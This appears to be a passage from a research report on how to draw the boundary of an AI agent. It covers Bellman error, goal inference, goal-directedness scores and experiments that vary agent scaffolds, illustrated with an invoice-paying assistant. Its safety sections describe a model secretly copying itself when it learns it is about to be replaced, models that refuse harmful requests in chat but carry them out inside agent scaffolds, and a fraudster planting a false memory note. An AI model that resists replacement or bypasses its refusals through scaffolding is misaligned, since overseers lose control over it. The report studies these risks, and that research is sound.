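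Two standard quantities change with the state. An optimal policy earns the highest expected total reward from every state. The Bellman error measures whether a program's estimates of future reward are consistent with one another. Let *f*(*s*, *a*) be its estimate of the total reward to come if it takes action *a* in state *s*. If the estimates are right, each one equals the next reward *r* plus the estimate for the best action *a′* in the following state *s′*, multiplied by a discount *γ* because later rewards count for less:

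$$(\mathcal{T}f)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} f(s',a')\,\big], \qquad \text{Bellman error} = \|f - \mathcal{T}f\|$$

The error is the average size of the gap between *f* and the right-hand side.

One of Jiang's examples has two equally likely situations and only one action, which earns 1 point in the first and nothing in the second. The program ignores the difference and always predicts half a point. If the two situations are separate states, the prediction is wrong by half a point every time, so the Bellman error is 0.5. If we count whatever hides the difference as part of the environment, there is only one state, with a random reward. Half a point is then the correct expected reward, so the error is 0.

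The following case adapts Jiang's example of a changing optimal policy to the invoice assistant. Suppose each invoice names either the supplier's main account or its reserve account. The model first chooses whether to request the invoice through a web portal or by email. Portal invoices name the main account 90% of the time, and emailed ones 60%. The scaffold then shortens the invoice and drops the line naming the account, so the model always pays the main account.

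If the step that shortens invoices belongs to the environment, the optimal policy is to use the portal, because 90% of payments then reach the right account. If that step belongs to the agent, the states are full invoices, which include the line that shortening removes. The optimal policy can then use that line to pay correctly every time, so using the portal gives no advantage. An observer who saw the assistant always use the portal could therefore attribute to it the goal of paying correctly under the first boundary, but not under the second.

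Some things don't depend on the boundary. The assistant that always uses the portal gets 90% of its payments right wherever we draw the line. What changes is the standard for judging it. (Abel and colleagues cite Jiang's Proposition 10 for this dependence, but that proposition concerns whether data can verify the assumptions of a theorem. The quantities that change are in a separate list.)

Jiang also considers an extreme boundary that places every random number in the environment's state from the start. The environment is then deterministic, and the optimal policy is the one an agent would follow if it knew every random outcome in advance. This boundary is mathematically valid, but it would be a poor guide to behaviour because no real program can act on such knowledge.

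The boundary also affects what counts as repeating an experiment. Restoring a computer's entire memory also restores its random number generator, so the same chance events recur, whereas replaying the same inputs may produce different chance events. The building firm would have to choose between these two methods when it reran a week with its dummy bank.

### Swapping the agent and the environment

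Even with the line fixed, the mathematics may not determine which side is the agent. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define an agent as a function that takes a history ending in an observation and gives a probability for each possible action. An environment takes a history ending in an action and gives a probability for each possible observation:

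$$\text{agent}: \mathcal{H}_{\ldots O} \to \Delta(\mathcal{A}), \qquad \text{environment}: \mathcal{H}_{\ldots A} \to \Delta(\mathcal{O})$$

The definitions of agent and environment have the same form, so swapping the labels "action" and "observation" turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. For example, if we treat the model as the agent, its requests are actions and the scaffold's prompts are observations. If we treat the scaffold as the agent, these labels swap.

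The paper uses this symmetry to connect empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions can influence what it observes, with plasticity, which is how much its observations can influence its actions. Suppose the scaffold sends one of two equally likely prompts and the model always answers them differently. One bit of information passes from the scaffold to the model, so the model's plasticity and the scaffold's empowerment are both one bit. The paper proves that one side's plasticity always equals the other side's empowerment.

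It also speculates that a system is an agent if and only if it has some of both. This condition can't tell us which side of a boundary the agent is on, because if the model has both in its exchanges with the scaffold, the scaffold must have both too. To choose between them, we need something these definitions leave out, and the obvious candidate is a goal.

### Why behaviour fits too many goals

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually represent a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome. A function that assigns zero to every outcome fits any behaviour, because every policy earns zero and is therefore optimal. So we can't rule out that the invoice assistant is indifferent to every outcome, however long we watch it.

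*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates this problem from two others. The first is that rewards have no natural units, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The second is that a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. No experiment can remove either source of doubt, but neither matters much in practice, because a change of units doesn't affect behaviour and the zero function predicts nothing.

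The other, more serious problem is that two goals that really differ may both make the same behaviour optimal in a particular environment. Amin and Singh describe an agent that always takes the shortest route through a maze to a square *x*. It may care only about *x*, or it may also like a square *y* that lies on some of the shortest routes. Moving the walls can help tell which explanation is right. In one rearranged maze, the agent goes to *y* and stays there when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4. This shows that it likes *y* and gives some idea of how much it values each square.

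If an experimenter can rearrange the environment at will, and the reward function is not constant, they can recover the function to any desired precision, apart from its units. They first offer the agent choices between pairs of outcomes to find the best and the worst. Then, for each remaining outcome, they offer a choice between that outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjust the odds to find where the agent switches. One environment can contain many such choices, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of outcomes.

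This proof assumes an agent that always acts optimally for the same reward function. Arghal and colleagues doubt that such assumptions hold for agents built on language models. Some goals may not fit a reward function at all. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that preferences must satisfy five axioms to be captured by a reward function, including that any two outcomes can be compared. A firm with no settled view on how much delay it would accept for a given level of fraud protection would not meet that condition.

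### Removing the payment limit

Suppose three invoices arrive, for £400, £900 and £5,000, and the assistant has to pay one of them. The model proposes the largest, but the scaffold rejects it because it exceeds the £1,000 limit. The model then proposes the £900 invoice, which the assistant pays.

If we draw the boundary around the model, its goal seems to be "pay the largest". If we draw it around the model and scaffold together, the goal seems to be "pay the largest under £1,000". Someone who sees only the payments can't choose between these, and waiting for more of them doesn't help. Now suppose the operator removes the limit and the same three invoices arrive again:

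| Goal attributed | Friday's invoices | Next week's: £300, £600, £2,000 | Friday's again, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: pay the largest | £900 | £600 | £5,000 |
| Model and scaffold: pay the largest under £1,000 | £900 | £600 | £900 |
| Zero reward | anything | anything | anything |

The assistant pays £5,000, as only the first attribution predicted.

The second description, "Pay the largest under £1,000", was accurate for the old system, and a bank could have relied on it for as long as the limit stayed in place. The scaffold was inside the boundary, so removing the limit changed the system rather than proving the description wrong. But the operator could not have used the description to predict what would happen without the limit.

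The test doesn't always favour the narrower boundary around the model. If the model had also learned to stay under £1,000, the assistant would have kept paying £900, and the goal "pay the largest under £1,000" would have applied to the model too.

The operator could also have checked a log of the model's requests, which would show the rejected request for £5,000. Reading the log is observation at a different boundary and takes less effort than an experiment, but it does not rule out other explanations. If the largest invoice was also the oldest and the second largest the second oldest, the model may have been paying the oldest invoices first. The operator could test this by submitting a small old invoice and a large new one.

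Interventions can show that some goal attributions are better than others when observation alone can't, but they rarely rule out all but one. In this case, the goal "Pay the largest under £10,000" would also have predicted everything that happened.

### What a known goal leaves open

Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do in new conditions, because its behaviour also depends on what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes an AI system that chooses between two treatments and whose goal is for as many patients as possible to recover. It has learned the effect of each treatment correctly. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level.

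The paper gives two models of the disease that the system might have learned. They agree on everything in the existing data, where the first treatment works for 40% of patients and the second for 60%. For patients on the new drug, one model implies recovery rates of 20% with the first treatment and 80% with the second, so the system would choose the second. The other model implies 80% with the first and 40% with the second, so the system would choose the first. The system's past behaviour doesn't show which model it uses.

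Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour can sometimes rule out particular decisions under a specified change, and that data from several environments narrow the possibilities further. But if the agent knows only that something will change, and not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision. The invoice assistant's operator can try to predict the effects of a change described as "we are removing the payment limit", but "we are updating the scaffold" is too vague for this.

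### A measure of goal-directedness

The score that MacDermott and colleagues calculated for the mouse, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, can also compare the goals attributed to the invoice assistant. It starts from a proposed goal, expressed as a utility function *U*, which works like a reward function. For every level of success that a system could achieve, from the worst to the best, one finds the most random policy that achieves it. The randomness (entropy) ensures that the prediction assumes nothing about the system except how well it does at the goal. For a single decision *d* in situation *s*, these policies have the form

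$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]\big)$$

When *β* is zero the choice is completely random, and as *β* grows the policy increasingly favours the best option. The score is the predictive accuracy of whichever of these policies best fits the system's actual policy *π*, minus that of a random guess among the *n* options:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\Big]$$

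A goal of zero utility predicts only random choice, so its score is always 0. This removes the tie between the zero reward function and more informative goals.

To calculate the score for the three invoices, we treat the model's first proposal as its decision and the invoice finally paid as the outcome. The goal "pay the largest" gives 3 points if the largest is paid, 2 for the middle one and 1 for the smallest. The goal "pay the largest under £1,000" gives 1 point if the £900 invoice is paid and nothing otherwise. With the limit in place, proposing £5,000 leads to the same payment as proposing £900, so both goals predict an even split between those two proposals. The model's actual choice therefore has a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3, and the score for both goals is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits.

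The table adds the same calculation for the model and scaffold together, where the decision is which payment to send and all three count as options. It uses a variant that MacDermott and colleagues mention, in which the score is negative if the system does worse than chance:

| Boundary | Goal | Limit in place | Limit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | pay the largest | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| Model | pay the largest under £1,000 | 0.58 | −0.58 |
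| Model and scaffold | pay the largest | 0 | 1.58 |
| Model and scaffold | pay the largest under £1,000 | 1.58 | −0.58 |

With the limit in place, "pay the largest" and "pay the largest under £1,000" score equally for the model, but the second gets the highest possible score for the larger system. Without the limit, "pay the largest" scores higher under both boundaries. The scores calculated with the limit do not indicate this change.

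The analyst must specify in advance which variables are decisions, and either a utility function or a set of variables that the goal might concern. They must also be able to try different policies in the environment, so records of past behaviour are not enough. The choice of variables can make the result meaningless. Any policy without randomness gets the highest score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would not be informative. If the analyst leaves out the variable that the system's goal concerns, the score may be far too low.

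When the utility function is unknown, an algorithm can search for the one that best predicts the agent's behavior. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid world with a cliff along one side. They enlarged the goal from one square to a strip up to four squares long and calculated an optimal policy each time. The score for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9 as the goal became easier to reach, since reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But the score for the best goal the search found stayed between about 32 and 36, because the policies still led to the nearest part of the strip, and a goal narrower than the real one predicted that behavior better.

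The measure also does not reliably distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, it scores at least as high for that step as for the outcome. If the assistant can influence timber deliveries only by paying the supplier, it will seem to aim at the payment at least as much as at the deliveries. The cutting tests in *Discovering Agents* were designed to separate means from ends.

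### Later measures and a critique

Later work has tried to address what behaviour alone leaves out. Everitt and colleagues adjust for a model's abilities, and Arghal and colleagues combine tests of behaviour with evidence from a model's internal activity. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any such method can measure an objective property, and argue that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

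One of their reasons is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. This is a real difficulty, but experiments can test many of these possibilities, for example by swapping the cheese for a different kind. They cannot test every possibility, because one can always describe a goal in more detail.

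Their second reason concerns systems with several agents. The measure models one agent acting in a world whose other parts do not respond strategically. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the best choice for each depends on how the other chooses. The usual way to solve such problems becomes exponentially harder as the number of possible decisions grows. The invoice assistant could present the same problem if its model began to split large invoices because the clerk queried them, and the clerk then began to query small ones.

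Looking inside a system does not necessarily reveal its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that too many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. The result is weak evidence about language models, because the networks were very simple and the classifier saw only their weights, not their activity.

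Scores do measure only fit, as the objection says, but that doesn't make them subjective. Once the boundary, variables and conditions are chosen, the score is a fact about the system, and any analyst who makes the same choices will get the same number. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves propose to study goal-directed behaviour by simulating agents under varying constraints. Removing the payment limit in a simulation would be an experiment of this kind.

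## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model

Researchers have kept the model and changed the software around it in many real AI agents, as the building firm's operator did by removing the payment limit. Such a change can affect what a system can do. For example, the invoice assistant could not pay anyone without its payment tool. Changing the software can also affect what a system pursues. If the instruction in the scaffold's prompt were to choose the oldest invoice instead of the largest, the assistant would have the same abilities but use them differently.

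Experiments leave little doubt that scaffolds change what systems can do. The evidence that scaffolds change what systems pursue is weaker, partly because the answer can depend on where the agent's boundary is drawn, as it did with the payment limit.

### One model in several scaffolds

Most comparisons of scaffolds use software tasks, because automatic tests can check the results. In the SWE-bench family of benchmarks, each task is a real issue from an open-source project, such as a bug report. An agent resolves the issue if its changes to the code pass a set of hidden tests.

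*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading open-source scaffolds on 300 of these issues, all with the model GPT-4o. The model solved 184 issues in at least one scaffold, but only 147 in the best one. The best scaffold therefore missed 37 issues that the same model solved in another, and each of the other four missed between 65 and 82. Only 52 issues were solved in all five.

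GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current models. Luck may also account for some of the 37 issues, because a model's output is partly random, and five runs of a single scaffold would usually solve more issues in total than any one run. But *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found a similar pattern with newer models on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research from its code. Every task had at least one scaffold in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved it, and the same was true of GPT-5.4. Changing the scaffold also changed how the same model solved tasks.

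*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists published scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that people have checked. Mini-SWE-agent is a minimal scaffold that leaves most decisions to the model:

| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent with more tools | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 63.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 72.7% |
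| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | not listed | 76.2% |

The advantage of the developer's scaffold over the minimal one falls from 10.9 points to 2 as the models improve. However, according to the survey, its sources used different settings, such as how often an agent could retry. Those differences can affect scores more than the scaffold does. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) lists a run of Gemini 3 Pro in mini-SWE-agent with a reported score of 69.6%, 4.6 points below the survey's figure for the same pairing.

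### Dividing the credit

Bulut used public results to estimate how much of the difference between coding agents comes from their models and how much from their scaffolds. The analysis allows for the difficulty of each task and treats an agent's ability as a sum:

$$\text{ability} = \text{model effect} + \text{scaffold effect} + \text{pair effect}$$

The pair effect covers whatever is specific to one model in one scaffold. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in one company's scaffold. GPT-4o got 26% in that scaffold, one of its worst results, but 38% to 39% in two others.

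Across 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, models accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, scaffolds for 38% and particular pairings of the two for 9%. These figures are unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, which makes the effects of model and scaffold hard to separate. Bulut also analysed the 35 runs in which every model appeared in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models. In those runs, models accounted for 81%, scaffolds for 14% and pairings for 5%. The sample is small, so the scaffolds' share could plausibly be between 2% and 39%. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, models accounted for 88%, scaffolds for 8% and pairings for 4%.

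These percentages measure how much of the variation between systems each part explains, not how much of the work it does. Every scaffold in the sample let the model read and edit files, so that ability explains none of the variation, even though no model would have resolved any issues without it. The shares also depend on which systems are in the sample. The SWE-bench runs date from October 2023 to September 2026, when models improved greatly, so we would expect models to explain most of the variation.

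*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a more controlled comparison of three recent open-weight models, each in three scaffolds, on 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The scaffold affected cost more. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, although its success rate barely changed. Someone who drew the agent's boundary around the model alone could therefore predict how often Kimi K3 succeeds in these scaffolds, but not how much it costs to run.

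### Switching components on and off

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, switched five parts of a scaffold on and off independently: tool use, a working memory, and instructions to plan, to reason in a set format and to reflect on each step. Liu tested all 32 configurations on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, with 100 questions that require facts from several documents. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one.

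Over ten repetitions, the scaffold with only tool use averaged 0.233, while the one with all five components averaged 0.177. On school mathematics problems, the best combination (tool use, structured reasoning and reflection) got 43% right, while all five together got 24%.

To give each component a single value, Liu calculated Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. Imagine adding the components one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how much the score changes when component *i* arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of those changes:

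$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(4-|S|)!}{5!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

*S* is the set of components already present and *f* is the score. On the document questions, the value was +0.177 for tool use, +0.028 for structured reasoning, +0.004 for reflection, −0.016 for memory and −0.029 for planning. The five values add up to the difference in score between the full scaffold and no scaffold.

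A component's value also depends on the model. In single runs, adding reflection to tool use lowered the 8B model's score from 0.284 to 0.212, but raised the score of a version about nine times as large from 0.369 to 0.441. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 0.395 and 0.398 however many components the scaffold had.

Only the 8B result comes from repeated runs. The tasks also had at most four steps, so a memory was of little use. The invoice assistant, by contrast, has to keep an account number from Monday to Thursday, and if the file holding it is missing, the assistant can't recover the number by reasoning.

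### Whether stronger models need less scaffolding

The Claude Haiku result fits a common expectation that better models will work out useful procedures for themselves. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested that expectation with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-sol in an agent built on OpenAI's Codex software. The agent played games whose rules it had to discover (ARC-AGI-3), navigated labyrinths and did command-line tasks.

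Rodionov changed one instruction to encourage the agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A simple script then restarted the conversation with a reminder of the goal but no advice about the task. This raised average scores on ARC-AGI-3 by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. Labyrinth scores rose in seven of eight comparisons, while the command-line results changed little.

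A scaffold built specifically for ARC-AGI-3 still did better than the general agent, even with GPT-5.6-sol. To find out why, Rodionov moved the decision to restart a lost game from the model to the script. The model had already been free to restart, and its instructions described the convention for doing so. With the change, the general agent closed between 34% and 60% of the gap.

So these models still benefited from procedures that developers supplied, even when they already had the necessary information. But the improvements took more computation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of better organisation from that of extra thinking time. Handing restarts to the script also moved control out of the model, across the Cartesian cut, whereas training on tool use moves control into the model.

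### Questionnaires and actions

Success rates show little about what a system values. Researchers often study a model's values by describing a situation and asking the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are a poor guide to what an agent built on the same model would do. The inference assumes "scaffold-generalization", their term for a model's answers carrying over to its behaviour inside the scaffolds people use.

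Suppose a model is about to be replaced. A questionnaire would state this plainly, mention that the model could secretly copy itself, and ask whether it would. An agent would have to notice the news in an email, among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy. It would have to think of copying itself without being given that option, then do so through a series of commands, responding to the result of each. Its scaffold might also give it a memory and prompt it to plan. The agent therefore differs from the model answering the questionnaire in its inputs, possible actions, interaction with the world and internal processing.

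Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that models that usually refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry them out inside an agent scaffold. They also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues, who applied standard safety training to a misaligned model and found that it then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that the evidence is still preliminary.

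Some of the cited evidence concerns ability. One scaffold raised a model's success rate on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to 74%, but that is no reason to think it changed the model's values. The evidence about refusals is more relevant, because the model was able to refuse both with and without the scaffold. Even so, its dispositions may have been the same throughout. It may have learned to refuse requests that look like harmful chat messages, and the scaffold's prompts may not look like that. The operator would still have a system that does harmful things the model alone refuses to do.

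### Safety tests repeated across scaffolds

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models the same safety tests with and without scaffolds and scored 60,112 responses. The tests covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether the models refused the right requests. One scaffold, ReAct, let the model reason in steps and use three simple tools. Another had a second copy of the model criticise the first one's answer. A third, map-reduce, split each question into sub-questions, sent these to separate copies and combined their answers.

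Models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time without a scaffold, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Part of the drop under map-reduce reflected a lost ability to answer the questions rather than a loss of safety. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, but the copies working on sub-questions rarely saw the options. When Gringras restored the options on 200 questions, four of the five models tested recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing.

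On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, though the average across models hardly changed. An operator therefore can't assume that a scaffold that makes one model less sycophantic will do the same for another.

The critic is better evidence of a change in what a system pursues. Some questions in the bias test come with a passage that contains the answer, while for others the only correct answer is "unknown". With the critic, accuracy on questions with an answer in the passage fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, while correct "unknown" answers rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. In a follow-up, strong instructions to check for bias lowered overall accuracy for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mistral Large 2. The models could answer many of these questions without the critic, so it seems to have made the system put caution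 ahead of accuracy. The critic might instead have changed what the system believed, by making the passage seem unclear.

The experiment has another limit that matters for Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's argument. Its scaffolds answered questions rather than acting on the world, so it tested whether questionnaire answers stay the same in a scaffold, not whether they predict actions. The answers also depended on the question format. Opus 4.6 resisted sycophancy in 42.1% of multiple-choice answers but 75% of open-ended ones, although the formats also used different scoring methods.

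Scaffold type explained 0.5% of the variance in Gringras's results, while the choice of test explained 15.1%. The scaffold may matter more when systems can act. Gringras cites a study by Yin and colleagues of 750 tasks for embodied agents, in which the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did.

### How fully a model uses its abilities

Everitt and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness can help separate effort from ability. In their block-building tasks, every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the only job, even though the models could measure more carefully.

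Everitt and colleagues also changed the prompt. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, and telling it "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother" made it worse. The scaffold normally supplies this part of the prompt, so an operator could change how fully a model pursues a goal without changing its weights or tools. But the encouragement did not bring the model up to its full ability. The models also ranked in a similar order across tasks, which suggests that how fully a model pursues a goal depends partly on the model itself.

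They tested only goals stated in the prompt and used no elaborate scaffolds. A more direct test would put one model in several scaffolds and measure its abilities separately in each. If a scaffold changed the result but left those abilities the same, that would be evidence that the scaffold had changed what the system pursues.

To address the problem of ability, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to recover a model's picture of a maze and its planned moves. Probes are small programs that read information from a model's internal activity. The researchers could then judge each move against what the model seemed to believe. A model that walks into a dead end because its picture of the maze is wrong may still be trying to reach the goal.

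### Whether a group of models acts as one

Several copies of a model can also be components of one system. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested whether such a group has a structure that its members lack individually. Ten agents running GPT-4.1 each proposed a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know the size of the group. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

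If the total is 20 too high and all ten agents lower their numbers by 5, the total falls by 50, leaving it 30 too low. To succeed, the agents must respond differently from one another, with some making large changes and others small ones or none.

Riedl compared three sets of prompts. The first contained only the rules, the second added a persona (a described character) for each agent, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. The model was the same throughout, so any average difference between the groups came from the prompts.

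The analysis uses the idea of synergy, which is information that several variables provide together but not separately. Consider a staircase light with a switch at the top and another at the bottom. If both switches are equally likely to be up or down, the position of one says nothing about whether the light is on, but the two positions together settle it. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain how to divide the information that two sources *X*₁ and *X*₂ give about an outcome *Y*:

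$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = \text{redundant} + \text{unique}_1 + \text{unique}_2 + \text{synergistic}$$

For the staircase, the total is 1 bit, all of it synergistic. If two thermometers always gave identical readings, all their information would be redundant.

One of Riedl's tests asks whether the group's error predicts its own future better than the members' separate guesses do. Let *V* be the group's error and *X*ₖ be agent *k*'s guess, adjusted for its equal share of the target:

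$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{10} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

A positive score indicates synergy. Suppose someone flips both staircase switches every minute. The light stays as it was, so its present state gives 1 bit of information about its next state, while each switch alone gives 0 bits, and the score is 1. The score can be misleadingly low because the formula subtracts shared information once for each agent. If ten agents made identical guesses and each guess gave 1 bit about the next error, the score would be 1 − 10 = −9.

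Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled data. One shuffle mixed up which agent made which guess, and another shifted the agents' guesses in time relative to one another. If a score falls after a shuffle, it depended on stable roles or on the timing between agents.

Groups showed synergy under all three prompts, but it wasn't always useful. Groups given only the rules coordinated little. Personas gave agents consistent habits, such as guessing low, but only the groups also told to consider others combined their agents' different habits in a way that helped with the task. In those groups, the current guesses of any three agents were much more informative about the next group error. Riedl and Rosas report that neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with both did better (p = 0.014 for the interaction).

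The result shows that prompts can change how a group of identical models coordinates, but some of the tests examined only pairs or triplets of agents because a full decomposition is impractical for six or more variables. Riedl also did not set out to show that a group does better than a single agent.

Synergy is not enough to establish a group-level goal, since the staircase light has one full bit of synergy and no goal. The guessing groups did steer towards a target, but the task gave every agent that same target. We can describe each group as ten agents with a shared goal or as one agent made of ten parts, and the synergy scores don't support one description over the other.

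In a stronger case, the group would pursue something that none of its members' instructions mention. Suppose one of the building firm's sub-agents was told to pay promptly and another to avoid queries from the clerk, and together they kept the firm's bank balance near £10,000. The operator could move £5,000 out of the account. If the sub-agents then delayed payments until the balance recovered, and found another way to restore it when the operator prevented delays, a steady balance would look like a goal of the group. If they kept paying as before, the steady balance would have been a side effect of their separate instructions.

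## Evidence from inside the model: instances and personas

So far, this report has treated a language model as one component of a larger system, but the model may be too large or too small to be the agent. Providers use the same weights for thousands of conversations at once, and the model can answer as a different character in each. If the building firm uses one model to read the mail and to choose payments, the two jobs share every weight, but neither has access to the other's prompt. Each job is a separate instance, which is one running conversation or task. A persona is a stable character, with its own dispositions, that a model can produce in many instances.

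### Six candidate units

Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, lists six ways of drawing the boundary of an AI "self" that Douglas and colleagues had distinguished earlier in the year. Applied to Thursday's payment, they give different answers about whose goal it served:

| Unit | What it includes | Goal the payment would serve |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | the trained network, in every conversation it runs | one present in all those conversations, such as finishing whatever task it gets |
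| Instance | the run that began with Thursday's prompt | paying this invoice |
| Collective | all the instances running side by side | one that the mail reader and the payer share, such as keeping the accounts in order |
| Lineage | a model with its predecessors and successors | one that passes from version to version |
| Character | a persona, whichever instance produces it | one typical of the persona, such as being helpful to the clerk |
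| Scaffolded system | model, software, memory and tools | paying the supplier at the account on file |

Douglas and colleagues also tested whether models can adopt these boundaries as their own. Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026) note in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* that telling a model what it is can change what it does and what it reports about itself. If a model accepts a boundary, an operator may be able to change its behaviour by describing the model differently in the prompt. Loi points out that the model's acceptance doesn't make the boundary correct.

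### Chalmers on threads

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers, who invented Otto with Clark, sets aside whether language models really want anything. He says a system has a "quasi-desire" if observers can interpret its behaviour as showing that desire. He accepts that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map meets this definition, in a passage quoted in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025).

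Chalmers then looks for what has the quasi-desires. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarises his reasoning. He rejects the model, as an abstract function, because it doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different ones. He rejects a piece of hardware because successive messages may go to servers in New York, Texas and California, and each server handles many conversations at once. A virtual instance, which is the model's run through one conversation on whatever hardware, avoids both problems, but a provider may switch to another model partway through. Chalmers therefore settles on the thread, a series of instances in which each takes over the record of the conversation from the one before.

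This definition suits a chat better than the invoice assistant. On Thursday the scaffold composes a new prompt containing Monday's account number but not Monday's conversation, so the thread that paid the fraudster began on Thursday. Yoshizawa and Kanai's "functional self" could cover both days. It consists of the memories, beliefs about itself and goals that a system treats as its own, wherever it stores them. Memories count only if the system currently holds them, whatever their origin. If a fraudster planted the note "I have confirmed this account by telephone" and the assistant relied on it, the false phone call would be part of that self's past.

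Congdon objects that a thread need not have stable goals. A user can reverse the model's apparent desires in one message by telling it to act as a villain, but the thread continues.

### What an instance carries forward

A model writes one token at a time, running its network again for each. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that only the transcript and the fixed weights connect one step to the next, which he considers too little for any lasting entity. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache, and that components called attention heads use these results at each later step. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token uses 64,000 links to these stored results (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens).

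Some of what passes along these links resembles an intention. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A pattern of activity representing "rabbit" had appeared before Claude began the line. If a different model took over after "His hunger", it would receive those two words but not the plan to end with "rabbit", and might finish with "grew into a lifelong habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude, against Chalmers, that switching to a different model also means switching to a different mind.

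The 64,000 links make their reply to Birch look more decisive than it is. When a conversation moves to another server, the provider usually rebuilds the cache by running the same model over the transcript, and gets almost identical values. One can therefore calculate everything in the cache from the transcript and the weights.

A small, preliminary experiment on one model, Qwen 3 32B, shows that the cache can still affect later behaviour, even when the transcript stays the same. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which the model had come to describe itself as conscious. They shifted the cached values for its earlier replies towards those of an ordinary assistant and left the text unchanged. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original cache and a "language model" every time with the edited one.

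### Persona vectors

To make that edit, Beckmann and Butlin used a direction in the model's activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes each token. A persona vector is a direction that corresponds to a character trait. *Steering at the Source* (2026) describes how Chen and colleagues extracted such vectors in 2025. They wrote five pairs of contrasting instructions, one of each pair to induce the trait and the other to suppress it, and 20 questions likely to bring it out. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) gives an example of a contrasting pair: "Respond like a strategic planner" and "Do not plan or outline". The researchers average the activations at one layer of the network over each set of responses, and subtract:

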